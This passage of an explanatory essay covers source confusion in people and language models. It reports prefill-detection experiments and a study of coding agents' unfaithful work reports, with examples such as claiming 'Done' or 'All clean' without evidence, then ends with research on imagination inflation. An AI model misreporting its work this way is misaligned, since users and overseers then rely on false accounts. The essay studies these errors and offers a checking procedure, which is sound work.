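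In other conversations, the models were told after each answer whether it was right. Average accuracy was then about 57% for both kinds of word, which closed the gap between them, but overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 57.4% to 56.6%. In the multinomial model, g fell to about 0.50 while d stayed low, at 0.13. So feedback changed how the models guessed but did not, on average, make them better at telling the sources apart. Individual models differed a lot. With 10 pairs, Llama 3.3 improved to a d′ of 2.3, while the smallest Gemma fell to about −1, meaning it tended to call its own words external and supplied words internal. Feedback also made copying errors more frequent.

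A person can't look back at the earlier pairs after a delay, but in this experiment the pairs, including the blanks, were still in the conversation after the "delay". The models therefore mostly failed to use evidence they still had. The experiment did not test what happens after compaction, or when a model reads its old notes in a new session. It also couldn't measure whether the models recognised the pairs, because "new" was not one of the answer options.

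### Confidence against accuracy

In the immediate test, models were generally more confident in their correct judgements than in their wrong ones, which would help a reader discount the doubtful ones. After the delay, average confidence in right and wrong judgements differed by 0.001 points on the six-point scale. The identity of the model predicted the confidence rating far better than whether the answer was right.

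This average combines two small effects in opposite directions. Without feedback, confidence was slightly higher for right answers (by 0.06 points), and with feedback it was slightly higher for wrong ones. Llama 3.3 showed the clearest mismatch between accuracy and confidence. With feedback and 10 pairs, it became better at identifying sources but tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than its right ones. Its score for how well confidence separated right from wrong answers fell to 0.34, where 0.5 would mean that confidence was uninformative.

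People can have the same problem. Ranjan and colleagues cite a human study that used similar word pairs, in which participants were as certain of their wrong judgements about imagined words as of their right ones. They contrast this with weather forecasters, whose confidence is well calibrated and who find out every day whether they were right. A note that reads "90% sure the lamps arrived" is therefore of little use until someone has compared many such notes with actual deliveries.

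### Recognising inserted text

In related work, researchers study whether newer models can tell their own earlier text from text that someone else has put in its place. Developers can write the beginning of a model's reply and have the model continue from there, which is known as prefilling and leaves words in the model's turn that it didn't produce.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models about harmless preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text into the model's reasoning, its reply or an earlier turn, and asked whether any of its text came from someone else. The model could answer only "me" or "not me". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded but more capable than the models Ranjan and colleagues tested, detected 9%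 to 35% of the insertions that went against its preferences. It never attributed its own text to someone else. Its success rates on inserted and genuine text averaged 55% to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The perfect score on genuine text suggests that Opus 4.5 strongly favored answering "me", so the low detection rates may understate how well it could tell its own text from insertions. With the most helpful prompting the researchers tried, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning. But warning models beforehand that someone might tamper with their text also made them deny writing text that was theirs more often.

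Claude Opus 4.6 had the opposite bias on transcripts of coding tasks. It answered "not me" almost every time, even for most of the successful runs it had produced itself. A test containing only inserted text would have hidden this bias and made the model look highly accurate. In a separate test on conversations from public datasets, it was the best of 14 models at telling original assistant turns from replaced ones. Those original turns were presumably not its own work either, so it may have been noticing that a turn didn't fit rather than recognising its own writing.

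Much of the evidence the models used was superficial. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a coding run as their own if it had succeeded. Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally added to some messages, and removing the tags substantially changed the results. Anthropic's models also spotted inserted reasoning much more often after a different model had rephrased it, and models were worse at spotting insertions that imitated their own replies. Their judgement, like that of the students who imagined words in the speaker's voice, depends on how much the two sources resemble each other.

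Models also rarely pointed out a replaced turn unprompted. When Wang and colleagues simply asked them to continue the conversation, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned the replacement, and they seldom did.

### Looking for a trace of the model's own work

People can recognise a memory as self-generated partly from traces of the cognitive operations that produced it. Ranjan and colleagues' results give little sign of anything similar in language models, since most of the models they tested could hardly tell the sources apart after the delay. The models rated their own word pairs as more closely related than the supplied ones, by about 13 points out of 100. This difference could have helped them identify the source, but it barely affected their accuracy.

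Experiments at Anthropic in 2025 come closer to testing for this confusion in models. Researchers showed Claude models a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind and forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether they had meant to say it, the models typically answered that it was an accident. In another version, the researchers added a pattern of internal activity to the model before the forced reply, the same pattern it shows when it is about to discuss bread. The model then often said it had meant the word, and even made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the reply did not have this effect. The models therefore seem to judge whether they meant a word from both the text and what they were preparing to say.

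*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports two separate kinds of self-recognition. One can be measured without asking the model anything. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and five chat models were more certain of the next word when reading their own answers than when reading other models' answers to the same prompts. Llama 3.1 70B did not show this effect before it was trained as an assistant, and the effect was essentially absent in the smallest chat models tested. Part of the effect appears to arise because a model's own text contains fewer words that it would not have predicted. Self-generated text is therefore marked by ease of prediction in these models, whereas people recognize an image as their own partly by the effort involved.

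G. and Lindsey gave Llama 3.1 70B open requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". The model usually settles on a topic before writing its first word. When they started its answer with "Haggis is" and asked about it afterwards, the model could often report that the opening was not its own.

To find out how, they altered the intermediate results that the model stores while reading a prompt and reuses as it writes. They replaced the stored results for the open request with those for "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". The haggis opening now matched what the model had apparently planned, and the model stopped reporting an insertion. Across five topics, the swap lowered the probability of the answer "prefilled" from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the other. In all eight topics they tried, the reverse swap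 made the model disown answers it had written freely, at least with some timings.

The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer, just before its verdict. The model seems to compare the answer with a stored plan only when someone asks it to. Changing only the surprise signal did not change the verdict, so that signal plays no part in the comparison.

This is the closest known parallel to cognitive operations. Planning an answer leaves a trace that is separate from the words, and the model can later use it to judge whether the words are its own. The trace records what the model was going to write about, but there is no evidence that it records effort or steps of reasoning. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, give a reason for caution about reading more into such signals. They added patterns to the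 internal activity of large open-weight models and found that the models could detect something unusual but could not reliably identify it. Their wrong guesses were often common, concrete things. A model may therefore correctly detect that a passage is not its own but misidentify the reason.

An agent that returns to its notes in a later session has less to go on than Llama did, because the stored plan exists only in the conversation where the model made it, and the notes contain only the words. When the shop's agent reopens its file, it finds "40 units received" without whatever plan or inference led to that line. G. and Lindsey also used simple prompts, and say they don't know how self-recognition works when a model's own text alternates with tool results and files.

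An agent that recognised its own writing perfectly could still trust the false entry, "40 units received". It also wrote the line about the order, which the supplier had confirmed, so recognising its own writing would not help it tell the two entries apart.

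## Recognising inferences reported as observations

The false entry "40 units received" is an inference recorded without the words that would mark it as one. People make the same mistake when they remember an inference as something they read. Johnson, Bransford and Solomon published the experiment with the spy's document in 1973, and psychologists have since tested memory for inferences with single sentences. *Can we learn from errors?* includes the sentence "The karate champion hit the cinder block". Readers tend to infer that the block broke, and may later remember reading that it did.

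The sentence leaves open whether the champion broke the block. One can add "but did not break it" without contradiction, which would not be possible if the sentence were "the champion broke the block". Adding a "but not" clause is a quick test of whether a statement contains a conclusion or only suggests it.

Participants in that study read 16 such sentences mixed with 16 that stated the implied event outright, which made the pattern harder to notice. Having to retrieve a sentence from memory helped people correct a false memory of it. Picturing the sentences while studying them also reduces false memories, according to *Imagination Reduces False Memories for Everyday Action Sentences*, although imagining one's own past actions can increase them.

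People are more likely to remember a cautious statement as a firm one than a firm statement as a cautious one. In *Memory for Implied Versus Directly Stated Advertising Claims*, people read a story containing slogans. Some made a claim directly, such as "Alka-Seltzer stops common aches", and others only suggested it, such as "Alka-Seltzer helps lessen common aches". On a multiple-choice test, people often took a suggested claim for a direct one but seldom did the reverse.

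### Filling in a moment nobody saw

Hannigan and Reinitz (2001) studied inferences from pictures, in which people see an effect and work back to its cause. *Arousal—But Not Valence—Reduces False Memories at Retrieval* describes a version with photographs of a family dinner. One photograph shows pieces of a broken bottle on the floor, but none shows how the bottle broke. The later memory test includes a new photograph of a child knocking the bottle over. In *Working Memory Beats Age*, schoolchildren taking a test of this kind said "yes" to 39% of the unseen causes of happy events, 46% for unhappy events and 47% for neutral ones. Some of these answers will have been guesses, so showing how much the inference contributes requires a comparison group.

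In *Event completion*, Strickland and Keil (2011) showed 58 adults half-minute videos of people launching things, for instance by kicking a ball or throwing a card. They cut the moment of contact or release, about 0.4 seconds, from half of the videos. After that point, one group saw the object in flight, and another saw something irrelevant, such as a person walking. A third group saw the same footage as the first, but with its segments in reverse order. Everyone then looked at still pictures and said whether each had appeared in the video. Strickland and Keil repeated the experiment with new videos and another 58 people.

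| Footage in the video | "Saw" the missing moment, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Object in flight after the gap | 74% | 55% |
| Something irrelevant after the gap | 51% | 28% |
| Same as the first row, but scrambled | 47% | 27% |

The groups did equally well on other pictures that had not appeared, so a general habit of answering "yes" cannot explain the difference. Slow forgetting cannot explain it either, because in the first experiment the picture of the missing moment sometimes came up only a second after the video ended, and 78% of the answers were still wrong.

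In the second experiment, people who saw the object in flight also said "yes" to 96% of the contact pictures that really had been in the video. If half of all videos include the contact, a "yes" from this group would be right 64% of the time (96 out of 151), compared with 75% (83 out of 111) for people who saw irrelevant footage, so a plausible continuation makes a witness's report less informative.

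*Causality and continuity close the gaps in event representations* (Kominsky, Baker and colleagues, 2020) used animations of unfamiliar machinery launching a ball, to test whether people were simply recalling what a kick usually looks like. Of the 206 participants, those who saw the ball go on to hit something reported the unseen launch 71% of the time, compared with 38% for those who saw an unrelated ending. A third group saw the launch followed by an unrelated ending, and 82% of their answers were correct, so the unrelated ending had not just erased people's memory of what came before it.

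Warnings and attention do not prevent the error. In Papenmeier, Brockhoff and Huff (2019), *Filling the gap despite full attention*, 64 students watched clips from a professional football match after the researchers had told them exactly which moment might be missing. They still reported seeing a contact with the ball that the clip had left out, and did so more often when the next scene showed the ball flying off than when it was unrelated. Seeing the ball fly off did not make them better at spotting contacts that were shown, so they were worse at telling shown contacts from missing ones. Their confidence was not specifically lower when they made these extra errors. In earlier work by the same group, elite referees also filled in missing contacts.

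A second experiment, with 40 students, tested whether viewers anticipate the kick from the player's run-up. If so, they should also have reported the contact when a white screen followed the gap. The extra errors appeared only when viewers saw the ball flying, which suggests that people infer the kick from its result.

In *Object persistence explains event completion*, Boger and Strickland (2025) argue for a simpler cause, which is that once people have seen an object, they tend to remember it as present throughout. In the first of eight experiments, people watched two-second animations of a shot at goal. When the ball appeared in only one half of the animation, they wrongly remembered it in the other half more often than when there was no ball. The difference was 12.5 or 18.1 percentage points, depending on the half. The effect remained when the researchers removed the players, shuffled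 the frames or put a wall in the way, but it disappeared when the test picture showed a different object from the one in the animation.

This could explain why about half of the viewers in the first 2011 experiment reported the contact even after irrelevant footage. It is less clear why scrambling the footage lowered the rate from 74% to 47%, since the ball appeared in both versions. Boger and Strickland acknowledge that other cues can change the strength of the effect, and causality may well be one of them.

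### Why the inference leaves little trace

Someone who reads that Dorothy poured water on a bonfire and that the bonfire went out has to infer that the water put it out, or the two sentences would be unrelated. Strickland and Keil cite evidence that readers of this passage are quicker to confirm that water extinguishes fire than readers who learn that Dorothy poured the water next to the bonfire. Readers make this inference as part of understanding the story, without weighing it against other possibilities.

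A quick inference leaves hardly any cognitive operations to remember, as did completing the easy half shapes in Finke and colleagues' experiment. A detective who spends an hour working out how a bottle broke will remember the reasoning, but someone who sees the pieces on the floor and immediately concludes that it fell probably won't.

People who "remember" the kick did see the player, the ball and the pitch, so most of the memory is accurate. Strickland and Keil suggest that the mind inserts the missing part when it compresses an event for storage. These experiments did not measure cognitive operations directly, so the explanation remains an interpretation. It fits the finding about confidence, since people with no trace of having inferred the kick would have little reason to doubt it.

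Trying harder to remember is therefore a poor remedy. The football viewers would have done better to replay the clip frame by frame. A reviewer can often make a similar check on an AI agent by comparing its report with the execution log.

### What coding agents get wrong in their reports

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared coding agents' claims with records of the agents' work. They drew the claims from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, starting with cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 claims, some of which fit more than one category.

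| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | "Done", when the changes had gone to the wrong copy of the project |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | 14 pending tasks, when the directory listed 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | One possible cause of silent audio, given as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | A fix "already on" a set of changes that had been final for an hour before the fix existed |

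Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful if the records contradict it or do not support it. This is broader than an overclaim, because the agent may have done the work it reports. Only 13 of the 339 claims (3.8%) misstated whether or when an action happened, or what it changed, a category that would include a plan reported as done. Far more often, the agent had done real work but misreported what that work had achieved. A reviewer who only checks whether the agent ran a command will miss most of these errors.

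Among the claims of overstated success, 110 said that something was complete or correct when an identifiable part was not. Another 71 promised that the software would work in some situation that it did not handle. The remaining group, 56 claims, is closest to the karate champion: the agent made an edit or passed a limited check, and reported a further effect as if it had followed. (Two claims fit more than one of these groups.)

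These proportions describe only errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted. Users probably notice a feature that still doesn't work more easily than a wrong explanation of why it works, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of all errors.

To estimate how common unfaithful claims are, Yang and colleagues separately examined 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and more than one in 100. The scores they published for their detector imply that only about one in five individual claims were unfaithful (484 of the 2,356 used to test it). The sessions came from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, so the rate may be different inside companies.

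When users challenged a claim, correcting it took a median of three further user turns and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity. Some longer cases raised the averages to 4.3 turns and 12.7 minutes.

### Two claims and the observations they lacked

In one case, an agent had to check code with Biome, a tool that looks for errors and bad formatting. The agent filtered the output to keep only lines containing the word "Checked". The only line left showed that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean."

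The agent had observed that the check ran and that Biome changed no files. It inferred that Biome had found nothing wrong. But a tool can find a problem without fixing it, and a later check did turn up a formatting error. The agent had not seen the rest of Biome's output, where such problems would appear, because its own filter had removed it.

In the other case, a user reported that a program kept failing because tables were missing from its database. The agent added calls to a routine meant to create them and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program need them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent then found that the routine discarded all its database commands because each block of commands began with a comment.

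Here the agent had observed only that the new calls were in the code. It inferred that they would run properly and create the tables. To observe that the repair worked, it would have had to restart the server and then list the tables or repeat the failed operation. The user's restart was the first test of the claim.

The "but not" test shows that both claims were inferences. "Biome applied no fixes, but the code was not clean" and "the agent added the calls, but the tables did not exist" both make sense. The database agent reasoned forwards from a cause to its expected effect, as readers do with the cinder block, whereas the football viewers reasoned backwards from an effect. Yang and colleagues studied the reports, not the processes inside the models, so the errors resemble those of human memory but may arise from different processes.

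### A detector that checks each claim

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare a complete report with the record of the work that came before it. It picks out the checkable claims, looks for evidence on each, and returns a verdict with its reasons. It uses the four categories as a guide to what to look for, such as whether a test result belongs to the version named in the report.

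For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims found (recall) | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Share of alarms that were right (precision) | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |

F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. FaithDetector missed 63 of the 484 unfaithful claims and raised 42 false alarms, while the simple question missed 195 and raised 78. One agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page, but the list had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector caught this difference, which the simple question missed.

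The comparison doesn't show whether the categories or the more methodical procedure made the difference. Yang and colleagues used their own annotations as the correct answers, and they acknowledge that the annotations and the detector may share errors. The precision also depends on the proportion of claims that are unfaithful. If it were 5% instead of 21%, and the detector's error rates on faithful and unfaithful claims stayed the same, only about 67% of its alarms would be right.

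### When a normal inference is good enough

Some of FaithDetector's false alarms are debatable. In one, an agent reported that the command "npm install" had generated the file package-lock.json. The command downloads the packages that a JavaScript project needs and normally writes this file to record their exact versions. According to the log, the file was absent beforehand and the installation then succeeded in the same directory, but the agent never checked for the file afterwards. FaithDetector flagged the claim, while the human annotators accepted it.

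The annotators had good reasons. The command ordinarily writes the file, a great many people have used it, and the log showed that it had succeeded. The agent also knew the file was new because it had seen the directory without it. The inference could still fail, for example if npm had been configured not to write the file, but such exceptions are rare and easy to name.

The database repair had much weaker support. The routine was specific to one project, the tables were already missing, and the agent had not seen the routine create anything. Support for the lamp delivery was in between. Suppliers usually deliver on the promised day, but late deliveries are common enough that a careful shopkeeper would wait for the boxes to arrive.

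An inference can therefore be good enough to act on and still not be an observation. Whether it is good enough to record as fact depends on how often it fails, how much harm an error would do and how hard it is to check. Small risks also add up in a long record. If each of 20 independent inferences is 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is about 82%. In the package-lock case, an agent could have listed the directory with one short command, so it had little reason not to check if anybody was going to rely on the file. If nobody was, "npm install succeeded" would have been accurate and almost as useful.

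### Finding the step that could have shown a claim false

The filtered Biome output would have looked the same whether or not the code contained errors, and the edit to the database program would have been saved whether or not it worked. Neither could count as evidence for the result. A reviewer can look for this weakness in any claim about an outcome:

1. Separate what the agent did from what it says came of it. If "but not" fits between the two, the outcome needs evidence of its own.
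2. Work out what the agent would have seen if the outcome had not happened. For the database, this would be another missing-table error.
3. Look in the execution log for a step that could have shown this, and read its full result.
4. Check that the step came after the last relevant change and tested the right thing. One agent in Yang and colleagues' study pushed a fix and called the service "deployed and healthy", but the health check described the previous version. Another tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and reported that it should start normally, and it hung when the user tried it.
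5. If the log contains no such step, run one, or cut the claim back to what the log supports.

Yang and colleagues recommend making such checks routine and spending the most effort on claims people rely on when deciding what to accept, deploy or build on. In the shop, "40 units received" is one of these claims, because restocking depends on it. A stockroom count could show that it is false, but rereading Monday's order could not, because the order would look the same even if the van had broken down on the way.

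## Recognising imagined actions remembered as performed

People can also remember an event because they imagined it. An employee in the lamp shop who keeps picturing how they will raise the number on the website may later believe they have already done it. Psychologists call this imagination inflation, in which imagining an event increases a person's belief that it happened or their false memory of it. The football viewers who reported an unseen kick had watched the ball fly off, but a person who imagines an event may have no evidence that it happened.

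Brewin and Andrews (2016), in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, distinguish between believing that an event happened, having an experience of remembering it, and trusting that experience. A person may believe they visited New York at age two, because there are photographs, but remember nothing of the trip. Someone else may have a clear image of an event but think the image is false. Experiments on childhood events have mostly measured belief, while laboratory experiments on simple actions ask people what they remember doing.

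### Imagining childhood events

In the early 1990s, psychologists worried that some therapists were wrongly convincing patients that they had been abused as children. Some therapists had patients repeatedly imagine scenes that might have happened. In 1996, Garry and three colleagues tested whether imagining an event, without a therapist's authority behind it, could change what people believe about their childhood.

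Dudek and Polczyk (2025), in *Memory distrust and imagination inflation*, describe the procedure that became standard. People rated how likely it was that each of 40 events, such as breaking a window with their hand, had happened to them as children, from 1 (definitely did not happen) to 8 (definitely did happen). Two weeks later, they imagined four of eight target events, which the researchers had chosen because most people would rate them as unlikely. The researchers then pretended to have lost the first ratings and asked people to rate the events again.

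The participants were 38 students. Among target events that they had first rated between 1 and 4, ratings rose for 34% of those they imagined and 25% of those they did not. Most ratings stayed the same in both conditions. Large changes were rare, but Brewin and Andrews note that ratings rose to 8 for six of the 112 imagined events, compared with two of the 119 others.

People's ratings rose for 34% of the imagined events and a quarter of the unimagined ones, so the effect of imagining is the difference of nine percentage points. Ratings evidently also drift upwards for some other reason.

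### Would the ratings have risen anyway?

Pezdek and Eddy argued in 2001 that regression to the mean explains the whole result. When a measurement contains error, an unusually low score tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Researchers who pick out events with low first ratings should therefore expect the ratings to rise.

Suppose 90 people all hold the same settled opinion of an event, worth 4 on the scale, but their answers vary a little. On any given day a third of them tick 3, a third tick 4 and a third tick 5, regardless of what they ticked before. A researcher selects the 60 who first ticked 3 or 4, whose average is 3.5. Two weeks later, the same 60 average 4. Half of them have given a higher rating than before and only a sixth a lower one, although nobody has imagined anything. Meanwhile, the 30 who first ticked 5 have dropped to an average of 4, and the average for all 90 has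 not changed.

Pezdek and Eddy repeated the experiment, with some changes, on 43 students and 32 older adults. Low ratings tended to rise and high ones to fall, whether or not people had imagined the events. Ratings of unlikely events rose in 39% of cases after imagining, by an average of 1.13 points, and in 25% of cases without it, by an average of 0.68 points. The difference was not statistically significant, and they concluded that imagination inflation was an artefact.

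Garry and colleagues replied the same year. They agreed that regression raises low ratings, but pointed out that it does so in both conditions, so it cannot explain why ratings rise more for imagined events. In the example, suppose imagining the event adds one point to the second rating of one person in five.

| People who first ticked 3 or 4 | Did not imagine the event | Imagined the event |
|---|---|---|
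| Average first rating | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Average second rating | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Share whose rating rose | 50% | 57% |

Imagination accounts for 0.2 points of the 0.7-point change among people who imagined the event. Comparing them with the other group shows that the remaining 0.5 points is regression, which would otherwise be counted as part of the effect.

Pezdek and Eddy also expected a real effect to raise high ratings as well as low ones. Garry and colleagues saw no reason to expect this, since imagining a real event with the wrong details might make a person less sure that it happened. Pezdek and Eddy had also used ratings of the unimagined events to predict how much regression alone would raise ratings of the imagined ones, and found no additional rise. Garry and colleagues replied that this method cannot detect an effect that raises every rating by the same amount, because the calculation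 removes that rise along with the regression.

The reply is convincing about the logic, but the original result is still weak evidence. The 1996 significance test treated the eight events, not the 38 people, as the cases. Brewin and Andrews object that one person's answers about several events are not independent, so the usual tests do not apply. The gap also shrinks when one counts all the target events, including those the students already thought likely. Ratings then rose for 42 of 152 events they had imagined (28%) and 38 of 152 events they had not imagined (25%).

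Later experiments provide a better test of regression. Brewin and Andrews looked at nine data sets that included average ratings and showed a significant effect of imagining. If regression were a strong influence, ratings of the unimagined events should have risen in almost every set. They rose in five and fell in four, so regression probably contributed little.

An experiment avoids the regression objection if researchers randomly choose which events each person imagines, and the imagined and unimagined events have similar first ratings. Analysing every event, rather than only those with low first ratings, helps because regression doesn't change the overall average. Researchers can also do without first ratings if they control what originally happened.

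### Actions the researchers can check

Goff and Roediger (1998), in *Imagination inflation for action events*, used the third method. In a first session, people heard simple instructions such as "Break the toothpick". They performed some of the actions, imagined performing others and only heard the rest. In a second session, between ten minutes and two weeks later, they imagined some of these actions and some new ones, one, three or five times each. In a final test, they had to pick out the actions from the first session and say whether they had performed, imagined or only heard each one.

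The more often people had imagined an action in the second session, the more often they wrongly remembered performing it in the first. This happened with actions they had only heard about and with actions that had not come up in the first session.

The design also answers the objection that imagining a childhood event might bring back a real memory of it, because Goff and Roediger knew exactly which toothpicks people had broken. Mazzoni and Memon addressed the same objection differently, in a study that Brewin and Andrews describe. Mazzoni and Memon asked 72 students to imagine either having a milk tooth extracted or having a skin sample taken from a little finger, a procedure that doctors had never used in that country. Belief that the event had happened rose in both cases, so recovered memories cannot be the whole explanation, but the rise for the skin sample was less than half a point.

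A person who falsely answers "I performed it" about an action that was new in the second session makes two errors. They place the action in the wrong session and remember it as performed when they only imagined it. Some of these answers may have been guesses about actions that repeated imagining had made familiar, but the rise in false answers does not show how many.

### Bizarre actions

People can make this error even when the action is so strange that they might be expected to know whether they had done it. *Who is susceptible in three false memory tasks?* (Nichols and Loftus, 2019) describes an experiment by Thomas and Loftus in which repeated imagining led people to report that they had performed both everyday actions, such as flipping a coin, and bizarre ones, such as kissing a magnifying glass.

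*Do you remember proposing marriage to the Pepsi machine?* (2006) tested the method outside the laboratory. On a walk around a campus, one group was told to perform or imagine various actions, such as the one in the title. Another group watched the experimenter perform the actions or imagined the experimenter doing so. The next day, both groups went on a second walk, which included some of the same actions and some new ones. Two weeks later, they took a memory test about the first walk. Imagining an action once was enough to produce false memories that it had been performed, in both groups and for both familiar and bizarre actions.

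Plausibility could still matter despite these results. Proposing to a vending machine is absurd in ordinary life, but it was plausible on a walk where an experimenter kept giving such instructions. A person has much better grounds for rejecting a memory of a flying pig. The evidence on plausibility is mixed for childhood events. In one experiment with 145 students, included in Brewin and Andrews' review, imagining significantly raised belief only for a plausible event, while in another it also raised belief in less plausible ones.

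Repetition seems to matter less for childhood events than for actions in the laboratory. Bays and colleagues had 135 students in one experiment and 151 in another imagine childhood events once or five times, and found no significant effect of imagining in either experiment. This may be because the laboratory test is much harder. Participants have to remember what they did with one toothpick among dozens of equally trivial objects, whereas most people have some independent idea of whether they ever put a hand through a window.

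### Source confusion or familiarity

According to one explanation, which applies the feature model to one's own actions, people mistake an imagined action for a memory because the image contains sights, sounds and the feeling of movement. According to another, imagining an event makes it come to mind more easily, and people take this ease as a sign that it happened. If so, the image need not resemble a memory.

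The effect of sensory detail is the best evidence for source confusion. Nichols and Loftus cite a 2003 experiment in which people were more likely to show imagination inflation when they imagined an action with elaborate sensory detail than without it. They conclude that familiarity may contribute to imagination inflation, but that source confusion has an additional effect.

The point of view people take when imagining an event also seems to matter. People tend to remember recent events through their own eyes and old ones as if watching themselves from outside, so an imagined childhood event should seem more like a real memory when pictured from outside. Brewin and Andrews' review includes two experiments on this, with 47 and 64 students. In both, imagining an event significantly raised belief that it had happened only when students pictured it from outside. Familiarity alone would not predict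 this, unless events are also easier to picture from outside.

Even so, in an experiment where participants imagined simple actions several times, false memories of performing the actions differed from true ones in perceptual detail, emotion and the remembered feeling of movement. The differences were smaller after five imaginings but did not disappear, so someone who examined such a memory closely might still have found a clue to its origin.

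If familiarity were enough to raise belief in an event, paraphrasing the event should raise belief about as much as imagining it. Brewin and Andrews list an experiment in which 67 students imagined some childhood events and paraphrased others, up to five times. Imagining had no significant effect, and the average rises in belief were all below one point. This fits the idea that any attention to an event makes it more familiar, but the result would look much the same if neither task had much effect. In Mazzoni and Memon's experiment, belief fell for events that students had come across but not imagined, which counts against familiarity as the explanation.

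In *Imagination inflation with posttest delays*, Manning uses the familiarity account to predict that inflation should grow with time, because as people forget what they imagined, they become less able to explain why the event feels familiar. But source confusion could produce the same pattern, since people would also be forgetting the effort of imagining. A longer delay is therefore a poor way to tell the two explanations apart.

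Age could in principle separate the explanations. Older adults are generally worse at remembering sources, so Pezdek and Eddy expected them to show more inflation if it was real, but the older adults did not. Garry and colleagues replied that familiarity hardly changes with age, so an effect based on familiarity would be about the same in young and old. They also questioned one of the events, finding a $10 bill in a parking lot before the age of ten. For participants who were ten in about 1933, the bill would have been worth nearly $120 in 2001 money, and there were far fewer cars.

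Dudek and Polczyk describe an experiment in which Sharman and colleagues tried to block each route separately. One group imagined the childhood events through their own eyes, which should make the images less like old memories. Another group rated the plausibility of the same events in a questionnaire just before the second rating, which gave them a reason to find the events familiar even if they had never happened. Neither measure prevented inflation on its own, but people who received both showed none.

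The simplest reading is that either route can lead people to remember an imagined action as performed, so blocking only one doesn't prevent the error. Each measure may also have been too weak alone. *Imagination and Memory*, a review from 2000, found support for both explanations but did not settle which was the main one, and later experiments are still consistent with a mixture.

### Watching someone else

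People can also remember doing something they only watched. *When Do We Confuse Self and Other in Action Memory?* gives the example of someone who cooks dinner while watching a cookery programme, leaves the house, and then wonders whether they or the television cook switched off the stove.

In the first demonstration of what they called observation inflation, Lindner and colleagues asked people to perform some simple actions, such as shaking a bottle, and only read about others. The participants then watched another person carry out some of the actions. In a surprise test two weeks later, watching had increased participants' false memories of performing those actions themselves. Strictly speaking, this is a source-monitoring error rather than a failure of reality monitoring, because the action really happened but someone else performed it.

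The effect is weaker when the actor belongs to a group that the observer does not identify with. Kashihara, Kanayama and colleagues (2017), in *Attentive Observation Is Essential for the Misattribution of Agency to Self-Performance*, had 54 people watch videos of actions while concentrating on either the actor's performance or irrelevant objects in the background. They concluded that the effect occurs only when people attend to the action.

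The most popular explanation for observation inflation is that watching a movement activates some of the same brain processes as making it. The memory then contains traces of movement, which people normally take as a sign that they acted themselves. In support of this, observation inflation was weaker when people had to make interfering movements while they watched.

Neszmélyi and Pfister (2024), in *Observation inflation as source confusion*, doubt that the usual experiment can show this. The final test covers only the first session, in which nobody watched anything, so "observed" is not a possible answer. A participant who correctly remembers watching someone shake the bottle, but places it in the first session, has to choose the closest answer, which may well be "performed". The usual experiment also cannot show whether people mistake other people's actions for their own more often than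 the reverse.

Neszmélyi and Pfister therefore used a single session. In their first online experiment, people dragged a picture of an object into a box, commanded an artificial agent to do it while they watched, or only read the instruction. A second experiment added a test with a full set of answer options. People attributed their own actions to the agent as often as they claimed the agent's actions for themselves. This suggests that people confuse two similar sources and have no special tendency to take credit.

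The finding may depend partly on the task. Every action was the same drag of the mouse, with only the object changing, so the feel of the movement did little to distinguish people's own actions from the agent's. Breaking a toothpick leaves a more distinctive memory than moving an icon. Earlier results on adults have been inconsistent, but none of the experiments on shared tasks found adults biased towards attributing actions to themselves, a bias that young children did show.

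### How large the effect is

Brewin and Andrews found 19 data sets in the research on imagined childhood events up to the end of 2015. Seventeen included a valid test based on each person's average ratings. In 11 of those 17, imagining an event significantly raised people's belief that it had happened.

The rises were small. Fourteen data sets included average ratings before and after, and in 13 of them, imagining added one point or less on a seven- or eight-point scale. The averages stayed in the lower half of the scale, so people still thought the events had probably not happened. Someone who moves from 2 to 3, for example, is less sure that they never broke the window but still thinks they probably didn't.

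Sharman and Barnier found far larger changes when they had 78 students imagine pleasant and unpleasant events. Average belief in the imagined events rose from about 2 to about 5.5, but belief in events the students did not imagine also rose, from about 2 to about 4. Brewin and Andrews suspect that the wording was responsible, because the list included events such as giving someone a gift for no special reason. Almost everybody has probably done this, and a student who overlooked it on the first questionnaire could have remembered a real case when asked to imagine one.

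Only three of the childhood studies measured the experience of remembering. Imagining increased it in two of them, but the researchers did not report how many people formed a clear and complete memory. Stronger methods have more effect. In experiments where researchers supported a false event with invented testimony from relatives or doctored photographs, an average of 47% of participants had some experience of remembering the event, but only about 15% had what was probably a full memory. These procedures often included imagining too, so the figures reflect the combined effect of the techniques, not imagination alone.

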